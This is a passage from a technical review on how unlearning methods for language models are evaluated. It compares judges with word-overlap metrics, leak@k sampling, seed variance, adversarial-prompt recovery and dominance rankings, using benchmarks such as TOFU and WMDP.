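Such errors change a ranking only if they affect some methods more than others. They may affect gradient ascent and NPO more, because these methods lower the probability of one particular wording. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so the total for the other answers has to rise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* that much of the increase goes to answers that already had a high probability, which are often rewordings of the one the model was trained to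 avoid. They call this the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives the stored answer a probability of 90%, a rewording 6% and everything else 4%. If training lowers the stored answer to 1% and the rest keep their proportions, the rewording rises to 59%. ROUGE would then fall, although the model would still reveal the fact more than half the time.

### Replacing word overlap with a judge

Li, Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models that unlearned 10% of TOFU. The original model, when asked which language an invented author writes in, gives the stored answer that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model still answers correctly, "She mainly writes in English." But the ROUGE score falls from 1.00 to 0.20 and the probability of the stored answer falls from 0.98 to 0.06, which looks like successful unlearning. After gradient ascent, the model answers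 another question by repeating the word "always", and both metrics are zero.

Their alternative is a language model that gives each response two ratings from 0 (failure) to 5 (success), one for whether it is fluent and logical and one for how far its content departs from the original answer. Gradient ascent fails on the first and NPO on the second, so their order would depend on how the two ratings are weighted. Two examples are too few to establish a ranking. The NPO example is also weaker than it looks, because a model that had never heard of the author might well guess English. To show that NPO left knowledge behind, the judge would have to find more correct answers from the NPO model than from a retain model.

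Singh and colleagues use a stricter judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and classifies the response as correct or incorrect. It must check names, dates and numbers closely, and a refusal that still mentions the key name counts as correct. They also ask each question in several wordings, with and without solved examples from the retain set, and count the fact as forgotten only if every response is wrong.

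They compared this procedure with ROUGE on RWKU, using a small model, Phi-3-mini, that had to forget ten famous people at once. JensUn is their own method, which trains the model to reply "No idea" with a bounded loss. Lower scores mean more forgetting:

| Method | Blanks, ROUGE | Blanks, judge and rewordings | Questions, ROUGE | Questions, judge and rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 3.1 | 16.3 | 1.8 | 6.1 |
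| GradDiff | 4.7 | 22.3 | 1.6 | 22.1 |
| DPO | 22.5 | 48.2 | 19.6 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 22.5 | 55.4 | 22.3 | 50.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.1 | 73.3 | 34.6 | 68.7 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 48.5 | 89.1 | 46.3 | 74.8 |

The new procedure changes the ranking very little, although Singh and colleagues emphasize that it does change. The tau between the two rankings is 0.93 for fill-in-the-blank prompts, where the only difference is that a tie disappears. It is 0.87 for questions, where the only reversal puts JensUn ahead of GradDiff, which had led by 0.2 points under ROUGE. NPO stays ahead of gradient ascent in every column. The comparison leaves out RMU and SimNPO. It also introduces the judge and the rewordings together, so the reversal may not come from the judge.

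The learning rate matters much more here. The gradient ascent row comes from the lower of two learning rates. At the higher one, its judged scores fall to 4.3 for blanks and 2.3 for questions, which would move it from fifth place to first in both judged columns. But that model has also lost almost all its ability to answer other questions.

Judges have a larger effect on the ranking by utility. Singh and colleagues gave the original and unlearned models the same general instructions and had a judge score each pair of responses for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The win rate is

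$$\mathrm{WR}=\frac{\text{wins}+0.5\cdot\text{ties}}{\text{wins}+\text{losses}+\text{ties}}$$

from the unlearned model's point of view, so a model that writes as well as the original scores 0.5. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B after it unlearned 100 facts about little-known historical events such as the Cod Wars:

| Method | Forgotten facts still answered | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
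| Original model | 76% | 59.6 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 23.4 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 2% | 57.5 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6% | 57.6 | 0.27 |
| RMU | 12% | 49.6 | 0.37 |
| SimNPO | 32% | 57.7 | 0.10 |
| JensUn | 0% | 57.7 | 0.48 |

Among GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU, five of the six pairs change order between MMLU and the win rate, for a tau of −0.67. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO are within 0.2 points of each other on MMLU, so their order there means nothing. RMU's reversal is better supported, because it trails them by about eight points on MMLU but the judge rates its responses best of the four. SimNPO does worst on both forgetting and writing, despite its good MMLU score.

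The ranking in the forgetting column is more stable. When Singh and colleagues trained the models for longer on only the original wording of each question, these four methods kept the same order, although their scores moved by up to seven points.

### What the judge has to look for

Word overlap and a judge conflict most clearly on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) compared six methods on a version of TOFU adapted for such models. One is R²MU, a relative of RMU that also scrambles the activations behind the reasoning steps. Another is their own method, REDaCT, which does not change the weights. It detects the first sentence that leaks a forgotten fact, cuts the reasoning off there and steers the model into a refusal.

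The benchmark's original metrics for reasoning steps count dissimilarity from the stored reasoning as forgetting. REDaCT keeps harmless opening sentences such as "Let me start by recalling what I know about him", which often match the stored text exactly, whereas R²MU often produces long strings of punctuation, which match nothing. R²MU therefore scores better than REDaCT on both word overlap and cosine similarity for 385 of the 400 questions in the 10% task, even though neither output contains the forgotten fact. Final answers have a related problem, because a refusal that repeats the author's name from the question can have an overlap of 0.20 to 0.40 with the stored answer.

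A judge that checks only for leaks would not reverse this order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the forgetting in the reasoning steps at 0.999 for R²MU and 0.983 for REDaCT, where 1 is best, and found no leaks in the final answers of either. The difference appeared only when Maccoby and Wang also had the judge sort the final answers into leaks, fabricated answers, incoherent text and refusals. It labelled 99% of R²MU's answers as incoherent and all of REDaCT's as refusals.

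Replacing ROUGE with a judge corrects the scoring of rewordings and copied phrases, but whether gibberish counts as success still depends on the judge's instructions. The judge Singh and colleagues use for forgotten facts would give a perfect score to a model that only produces punctuation, so they also need their separate win rate.

### Whether another judge would choose a different winner

If changing the metric can change a ranking, changing the judge might too. Singh and colleagues had six people check 360 of their judge's verdicts. All six agreed with one another on 96.7% of the samples, and the paper concludes that the judge is well aligned with human judgement. But the 96.7% measures agreement among the six people, not their agreement with the judge. They also saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have influenced them.

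They also replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash as the judge. The original model's score rose from 76% to 77% and RMU's from 12% to 13%. These small changes are reassuring about the scores, but the comparison is a weak test of the ranking because both judges come from the same company and RMU was already 12 points behind JensUn. A one-point change could reorder only methods that were nearly tied.

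Maccoby and Wang compared judges from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o each labelled 100 final answers from the 10% task, drawn evenly from the six methods, and chose the same one of the four labels for 94. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so they also report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned its labels at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is 0.907, which implies that the judges would have agreed on about 35% of the answers by chance.

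Even strong agreement on individual answers does not guarantee the same ranking of methods. With 100 answers from six methods, each method has about 17, so a single changed verdict moves a method's score by about six points. Two of the three gaps between neighbours in this part of Maccoby and Wang's results are smaller than that:

| Method | Answers without a leak, 10% task |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model | 23.0% |
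| Gradient ascent | 19.0% |
| Training to refuse | 16.5% |
| GradDiff | 10.3% |

These percentages come from 400 answers per method, so one verdict changes them by only a quarter of a point. Disagreements between the judges could change the ranking if they favoured a particular method. For example, if GPT-4o found leaks in an extra 6% of the first method's answers but labelled the other methods' answers as Claude did, plain gradient ascent would overtake the first method. The order would stay the same if the disagreements went equally in both directions, and some disagreements, such as those between a fabricated answer and a refusal, wouldn't affect the leak rate.

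The overall agreement rate may also overstate how often the judges agree on difficult cases. About a third of the 100 answers came from R²MU and REDaCT, which almost always produce either gibberish or a plain refusal. If all six disagreements occurred among the other 67 answers, the judges agreed on only 91% of those.

The reasoning steps pose a similar problem. The judges rate them from 0 to 1 instead of choosing a label, and their ratings put the responses in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.963) but differ by 0.077 on average. That is more than the 0.066 gap between gradient ascent with the penalty (0.368) and without it (0.302). A judge that scored every method slightly higher would preserve their order, but one that scored a particular style of writing higher might not.

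Neither of these checks shows two judges ranking different methods first, so this evidence doesn't demonstrate a reversal caused by the judge alone. Researchers could easily test for one by having both judges label every answer from every method, then reporting the tau between the two resulting rankings and the agreement on individual answers.

### Counting any leak among several answers

Most evaluations judge a single answer to each question, usually produced by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Deployed models normally choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a user who asks the same question again may get a different answer. That answer may contain a fact that is missing from the greedy one.

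*Leak@$k$* measures this by taking $k$ answers to each question and keeping the score of the one that leaks most:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\leq j\leq k} S_j\Big]$$

Here $S_j$ is the score that a metric or judge gives the $j$th answer, with higher scores for more leakage. If the score is simply yes or no and each answer leaks with probability $p$, this becomes

$$\text{leak@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

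If a question has a leak rate of 5% per answer, the chance of at least one leak is 40% in ten answers and 92% in fifty.

In practice the leak rate is unknown, so the researchers generate 200 answers per question and count the number $c$ that leak. They then calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ answers includes at least one of these:

$$1-\frac{\binom{200-c}{k}}{\binom{200}{k}}$$

If 10 of the 200 answers leak, the estimate for $k=10$ is 41%, close to the 40% in the example. This estimate varies less than one made by generating only ten answers and checking whether any of them leaks.

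The result also depends on how much sampling varies the answers. A setting called top-$p$ restricts each choice to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, that set is often a single token, so repeated answers are nearly identical and leakage on TOFU hardly rises with $k$. At 1.0, every token is possible and leakage rises sharply with $k$. One unlikely token may be enough to start a leak. In only two of 500 answers, a model that had unlearned news articles revealed the price of a driving test, £45.50. Across those two answers, it gave the first digit an average probability of 0.18 and the last digit 0.86.

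#### How the order changes with more answers

Repeated sampling can reverse a ranking even if nothing else changes. In an invented example, method A always reveals 10% of the facts and never reveals the rest, while method B has a 5% chance of revealing each fact every time it answers. With one answer per question, B is better (5% against 10%). With ten answers per question, A still reveals 10% of the facts, but B reveals about 40% at least once.

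Such a reversal occurs once in the TOFU results for Llama-3.2-1B, which use the entailment score. NPO+ENT penalizes varied word choices. BLUR-NPO, which is unrelated to the BLUR benchmark, balances forgetting and retaining through a two-level optimization. LoUK is another recent method, and PMC trains the model on its own preferred answers. *Leak@$k$* introduces RULE, which repeatedly samples answers and adds any leaking ones to the forget set.

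| Method | $k=1$ | $k=16$ | $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.149 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Only LoUK and BLUR-NPO swap ranks when the number of sampled answers rises from 1 to 128, so the tau is 0.90. Their gap at $k=128$ is 0.05. Across 25 repeats of the sampling, the standard deviation at that point was below 0.01, so random sampling probably doesn't explain the swap. A second training run might still change the order.

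The formula that *Leak@$k$* proposes for summarizing these curves does not reproduce the swap. It is $L_k=1-(1-L_1)k^{-\gamma}$, where $L_k$ is the leakage with $k$ answers and $\gamma$ describes how fast it grows. With the published values of $\gamma$, the formula gives leakage of about 0.52 for LoUK and 0.54 for BLUR-NPO at $k=128$, so it still ranks LoUK ahead even though LoUK's measured leakage is higher.

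The plain objectives also keep their order between greedy and sampled answers, with BLUR-NPO ranked first by average leak rate, followed by NPO, NPO+ENT, SimNPO, GradDiff and RMU. NPO's average rises only from 19.0% to 20.5% with sampling, but this is the net result of two larger, opposing changes. Questions that were safe under greedy decoding leak 10.7% of the time when sampled, while those that leaked under greedy decoding do so only 62.4% of the time.

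#### Leaks and lucky guesses

All of these rankings place methods with less leakage higher, but a retain model has a leak@128 of 0.622 on TOFU from lucky guesses alone. If the aim is to match that model, RULE's 0.041 is a sign of over-forgetting, and RULE ranks last instead of first.

This standard also makes the ranking more sensitive to sampling. With greedy answers, the retain model leaks 8.3% of the time and BLUR-NPO is closest to it at 9.5%. With sampled answers, the retain model's average rises to 16.8%, and NPO is closest at 20.5%. Among the seven methods in the table above, NPO is closest to the retain model at $k=1$ and LoUK is closest at $k=128$. The tau between the distance rankings at those two values of $k$ is 0.52, compared with 0.90 when the methods are ranked by leakage alone.

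On the MUSE news articles, the plain objectives are even harder to tell apart at large values of $k$. At $k=128$, leakage, measured there by word overlap, is between 0.93 and 0.95 for GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, and 0.97 for the model before unlearning. The retrained model also produces correct answers. When a model that had never read the article was asked 64 times which number replaced 666 on a Polish bus route to a town called Hel, it gave the right number, 669, once. A user given all 64 answers would still have to work out which was true.

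## What makes the winner change

Rankings of unlearning methods change for at least four reasons. Unlearning objectives damage a model in different ways, and each test detects only some kinds of damage. Researchers compare methods applied at different strengths. Many differences between methods are small enough to be due to chance. Some tests may not measure remaining knowledge at all. Most reversals probably have more than one of these causes.

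### Objectives leave different traces

GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO make particular answers unlikely, RMU scrambles activations, and methods such as DPO and IDK+AP train the model to refuse. Each can make a model fail a question it used to answer, but they leave different traces, which different tests detect.

On TOFU, unlearning can leave a trace by pushing the stored answer's probability well below its level in a retain model. A memorization score rewards this drop but a privacy score penalizes it, so GradDiff could rank last under one of Dorna and colleagues' formulas and first under the other.

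Multiple-choice tests on WMDP compare only the four answer letters and so miss broken writing, which is how NPO and RMU could tie there and differ on written answers. An older comparison, by Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, measured accuracy both on all questions and on only those that the model actually answered. These are their WMDP biology results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where LLMU is gradient ascent with a retain term:

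| Method | Correct, all questions | Correct, answered questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| LLMU | 3.0% | 59.4% |
| RMU | 10.8% | 29.6% |

LLMU appears to forget more than RMU in the first column and less in the second. Dividing the first column by the second shows that the LLMU model answered only about 5% of the questions and the RMU model about 36%. The LLMU model's low score in the first column therefore comes mainly from failing to answer. Its 59.4% in the second column does not mean that it kept most of its knowledge, because the few questions it answered may have been easy.

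An attempt to recover knowledge works if it repairs whatever unlearning disabled. This may be why, in Fan and colleagues' tests, NPO held up better than RMU did against retraining on forget data but worse against unrelated training.

The wording of a question matters most for unlearning objectives that act on particular words. Dahal and colleagues found that inverted questions, whose answers the training never targeted, changed the ranking of methods on both models they tested.

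Which objective does better may also depend on how long a benchmark's texts are or how closely the forgotten material resembles the retained material. This explanation has the least support of those here, because RMU beat NPO in most of Kim and colleagues' results on TOFU and PISTOL, where close resemblance should have put RMU at a disadvantage.

An unlearning method can score well on word overlap by suppressing one wording of an answer, even if the model can still give the correct answer in other words. Sampling many answers to the same question exposes rare leaks that a single answer misses, which is how LoUK fell behind BLUR-NPO.

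Methods that leave the same trace can also change places, which suggests that different traces don't fully explain the reversals. NPO and SimNPO both lower answer probabilities, but Diamant and colleagues found that on Llama-3-8B, SimNPO ranked above NPO on direct biology questions and below it under adversarial prompts. RMU, the only one of their five methods that scrambles activations, was not involved in any reversal on that model.

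### Methods compared at unequal strength

A ranking by forgetting alone may only show which method the researchers applied most aggressively, as Hu and colleagues' comparison suggested.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, make methods comparable by mixing the weights of the original model, $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with those of the unlearned model, $\theta$:

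$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\alpha\,\theta$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is the original model and at $\alpha=1$ the unlearned one. They choose the largest $\alpha$ that keeps extraction strength on the retained material close to its original level, then compare extraction strength on the forget set. In their opening example, gradient ascent forgets more than NPO and NPO retains more. After mixing, NPO is better overall. The full TOFU results are less consistent (lower is better):

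| Model and forget set | Original answers: gradient ascent | GradDiff | NPO | Reworded answers: gradient ascent | GradDiff | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, 1% | 0.375 | 0.345 | 0.126 | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.070 |
| Phi-1.5, 5% | 0.296 | 0.414 | 0.377 | 0.235 | 0.005 | 0.151 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | 0.249 | 0.494 | 0.350 | 0.162 | 0.035 | 0.128 |
| Llama-2-7B, 1% | 0.133 | 0.029 | 0.254 | 0.023 | 0.186 | 0.170 |
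| Llama-2-7B, 5% | 0.703 | 0.339 | 0.110 | 0.477 | 0.317 | 0.278 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | 0.492 | 0.098 | 0.370 | 0.242 | 0.120 | 0.124 |

NPO beats gradient ascent in three of the six settings on the original answers and in five on the reworded ones. But this version of NPO has a retain term, which gradient ascent lacks. Against GradDiff, which also has a retain term, NPO wins in four settings on the original answers and in three on the reworded ones. Matching the methods on retention doesn't prevent reversals. Across the six methods that Wang and colleagues compared, the tau between the rankings on original and reworded answers ranges from −0.07 to 0.87, depending on the setting.

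Mixing also matches retention only approximately, at between 76% and 101% of its original level, and on a single metric, extraction strength. Dorna and colleagues found this the most reliable of the 12 metrics they tested, but two models with equal extraction strength on TOFU's retained authors may differ in how well they write or in what they know about other subjects. Matching retention on several metrics would be fairer, but a single $\alpha$ generally can't do that.

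### Chance

Unlearning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, so repeating a run with a different random seed produces a different model. Doshi and Stickland described training with LLMU and RMU as highly random, and their results varied significantly between checkpoints (saved copies of the model) even at the same settings. They evaluated checkpoints until they found one with low accuracy on the forgotten subject and acceptable scores on general tests. Selecting this way favours lucky checkpoints, so the chosen one will tend to look better than a typical run of the method.

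On benchmarks such as TOFU, the researchers first teach the model the facts, and this step is random too. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separate the two sources of variation. If researchers train $I$ starting models and run unlearning $J$ times on each, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma_{\mathrm{train}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{unlearn}}^2}{J}\right)$$

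where $\sigma_{\mathrm{train}}^2$ is the variance due to the starting model and $\sigma_{\mathrm{unlearn}}^2$ is the variance due to unlearning. Repeating only the unlearning step reduces the second term and leaves the first untouched.

Lanyon and colleagues' main experiments used image classifiers, with 75 starting models and ten unlearning runs on each. For the UNSIR method, the variance in accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 squared percentage points between starting models and 22.9 between unlearning runs on the same model. If ten unlearned models all came from one starting model, the standard deviation of their average accuracy would be 6.4 percentage points. If each came from a different starting model, it would be 2.5 points. Lanyon and colleagues report that the problem extends to language models on TOFU. They also found that teaching the TOFU facts to a small Llama model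 takes only about ten minutes, so repeating that step is practical.

Some comparisons are much more stable across training seeds. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* ran SimNPO on TOFU with and without an added loss term, using three seeds. The term improved the combined unlearning score by 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Comparing the two versions within each seed helps because variation that affects both cancels out. In Kim and colleagues' results on the smallest TOFU task, by contrast, the gap between SimNPO and NPO is far smaller than the standard deviations. Whether seeds matter therefore depends on the size of the difference as well as on the method.

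A limited number of questions adds uncertainty even if the models are fixed. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions. If they are a random sample of the questions someone might have written, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{1273}}\approx 0.012$$

for $p=0.25$. In Diamant and colleagues' results on Llama, RMU scored 0.250 and SimNPO 0.261, which correspond to 318 and 332 correct answers. If the two results were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 0.017, so the gap of 0.011 could easily be chance. The gap between the same two methods under adversarial prompts, 0.28 to 0.60, could not. Sampling error can therefore explain why the order on direct questions is unstable, but not why SimNPO does so much worse when someone searches for a prompt that works.

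Both models answered the same questions, so their results are not independent and should be compared with a paired test such as McNemar's, which ignores questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If RMU alone answered $b$ questions correctly and SimNPO alone answered $c$, the test statistic is $(c-b)/\sqrt{b+c}$, and a value above about 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Here $c-b=14$, so the difference would be significant only if $b+c$ were at most about 50. If two models guessed independently, exactly one would be correct on about 477 questions, giving a statistic of 0.6. Two models that nearly always choose the same letter would differ on far fewer questions, and a 14-question gap could then be significant without reflecting any difference in forgetting. The published accuracies do not include $b$ and $c$.

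*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare two models on probes that both answered. All its unlearning runs use one training seed, and it acknowledges that the test can't show how much the results would vary between seeds. It also recommends correcting for the number of comparisons. Five methods form ten pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce an average of 0.5 false differences per study even if all five methods were equally good.

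### Tests that may supply the knowledge they find

A test's ranking can also depend on something other than how much knowledge remains in the model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* gives evidence that some tests add information to the model or raise its score for picking up irrelevant cues.

One experiment used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, so its training data could not have included TOFU's invented authors. The researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on held-out questions. Accuracy rose significantly, although facts about one invented person should not help with questions about another. The model must have learned something about the format or how the questions were written. A tester who fine-tunes an unlearned model on retain questions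 could produce the same rise and mistake it for recovered knowledge.

Adversarial prompts raise a similar concern, because a prompt could in principle contain the answers itself. Łucki and colleagues used prompts of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so each prompt can hold roughly $100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx1{,}500$ bits. The researchers estimate that storing the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions would take some 1,430 bits, which would fit in one prompt. But the search that produced the prompts used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the answers to the others.

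They then deliberately overfitted a small Llama model to the WMDP biology questions and searched for a prompt that worked on it, again using only a few questions. Adding this prompt before the same questions raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This is better evidence that a prompt can carry information from one model to another, but it isn't conclusive, because the prompt may have helped the ordinary model use knowledge it already had. Repeating the search on the ordinary model alone would show how much of the gain requires the overfitted one.

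Diamant and colleagues' results are some evidence that these prompts don't just supply answers. On Llama, adversarial prompts raised NPO's score to 54% and RMU's to only 28%. If the prompts contained answers that any model could use, RMU's score should have risen much more. But RMU scrambles a model's activations, which may leave the model unable to use what the prompt supplies. In that case, RMU would rank first because its model couldn't use the prompt, and its score would be weak evidence of what the model had forgotten.

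The format of the retraining material may favour one method over another. The researchers retrained two unlearned models, one trained with NPO on multiple-choice questions and the other with RMU on documents. Each model generally needed fewer examples to recover when the retraining used the same format as its unlearning. Retraining both models only on questions could therefore make NPO look easier to undo, while retraining them only on documents could make RMU look easier to undo. Because the models differed in both unlearning method and format, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

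The scoring rule can also exaggerate how much unlearned knowledge a model recovers. An adversarial prompt raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 53.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but accuracy was only 26.3% when the model had to write its answers. A model's bias toward one letter can also distort multiple-choice scores.

A simple control for all these problems is to give the same prompt or retraining to a model that never had the knowledge, and subtract its gain from the unlearned model's gain. This works on TOFU, which has such a model (the retain model), but not on WMDP. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* therefore proposes limiting how much information an attack may add and reporting that limit.

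### What a claim of best generalization would need

Anyone who claims that an objective generalizes best is predicting its results on questions, models and training runs that nobody has tested. Evidence for the claim has to come from experiments that vary each of these three things while keeping other differences between methods small.

The comparison should match methods on retention, measured with written answers, questions close to the forgotten subject, and a general test such as MMLU. It should run each method with several seeds and compare methods within each seed. On benchmarks that teach the model new facts, the repeated runs should include several starting models.

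Evaluators should keep some types of probe entirely out of training, tuning and method design. If a developer trains on direct questions and tunes on paraphrases, a fair test could use inverted questions but not more paraphrases. Evaluators should also run every probe on the original model and, where one exists, on a retain model.

Researchers need to test unlearning methods on several benchmarks and base models because a ranking from one model often doesn't hold on another. At least one benchmark should first train the model on the facts to be forgotten, so that researchers can compare the result with a retain model, which was never trained on those facts. At least one should test knowledge from the model's original training.

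Finally, the paper should include the full table of methods, tests and models along with any combined score. Readers can then compute tau, reweight the tests or check whether one test produced the winner. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* recommends a similar table for leakage across answer formats. Dorna and colleagues went further by releasing more than 450 models, which lets others run tests the original study left out.

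Tuning each method and repeating its best setting over several random seeds would not take much computing time on small models. Dorna and colleagues put the time for one experiment on the 1-billion-parameter Llama at 15 minutes. Trying 27 settings for each of eight methods, then repeating the best setting of each over five seeds, would take 256 runs, or about 64 hours on one graphics processor. Larger models and additional benchmarks would take longer, but researchers could reserve those for the methods that do well in the small study.

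### Dominance instead of a single rank

Even with all this evidence, one method may be better on some tests and worse on others. A combined score hides the conflict behind a choice of weights. An alternative is to ask whether one method dominates another, meaning that it is no worse on any test and better on at least one. RMU and ELM on Zephyr-7B illustrate this, with Diamant and colleagues' biology results in percent:

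| Test | Better score | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Lower | 31.7 | 26.6 |
| Worst case under adversarial prompts | Lower | 36.4 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | Higher | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| MMLU biology subjects | Higher | 69.2 | 46.3 |
| Boundary questions | Higher | 47 | 28 |

RMU wins four of the five tests, but ELM does better on direct questions. ELM's lead there is 64 questions, nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

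By this standard, none of the five methods in the study dominates any other on either Llama or Zephyr. RMU comes closest on Zephyr, where it beats OrthoGrad on every test except direct questions and loses that one by only 12 questions out of 1,273. If differences within sampling error count as ties, RMU dominates OrthoGrad on this model.

Comparing methods by dominance doesn't require weighting the tests, but the result still depends on which tests are included. If each of two methods beats the other on some test, adding more tests cannot make either one dominate, so a long enough list will usually leave every method undominated. Removing a test can make one method dominate another. For example, someone trying to extract hazardous knowledge could ask for it directly, so direct questions arguably belong in the worst-case score rather than in a separate test. If the highest accuracy from any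 prompt is the only measure of forgetting, RMU scores 36.4% and ELM 55.8%, and RMU then dominates ELM. Researchers therefore need to justify their list of tests, and ideally they would choose it before seeing the results.

### Choosing the test that fits the purpose

Developers arguably don't need the method that generalizes best and should use the test that matches their purpose. Someone removing hazardous biology from a public model should care whether the model resists determined attackers and still answers harmless questions on related subjects. Someone honouring a request to delete personal data may care more about whether the model can be distinguished from one that never saw the data. A method can suit only one of these purposes, so a ranking that averages the two would help neither developer.

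This is a good argument about how to choose a method, and *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* also recommends designing evaluations around how people will use the model. But anyone who follows this argument would still have to test the methods on their own model, because published rankings on the relevant test may not hold for it. Diamant and colleagues' worst-case ranking, for example, changed between Llama and Zephyr.

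The argument also works best when the developer controls how people use the model. A company that uses a model only to classify documents can test that task, but one that runs a public chatbot can't know whether a user will ask directly, give an alias, correct a wrong answer or ask the same question fifty times. For the chatbot, part of the purpose of unlearning is to make the model forget across many kinds of questions, so a single well-chosen test is not enough.
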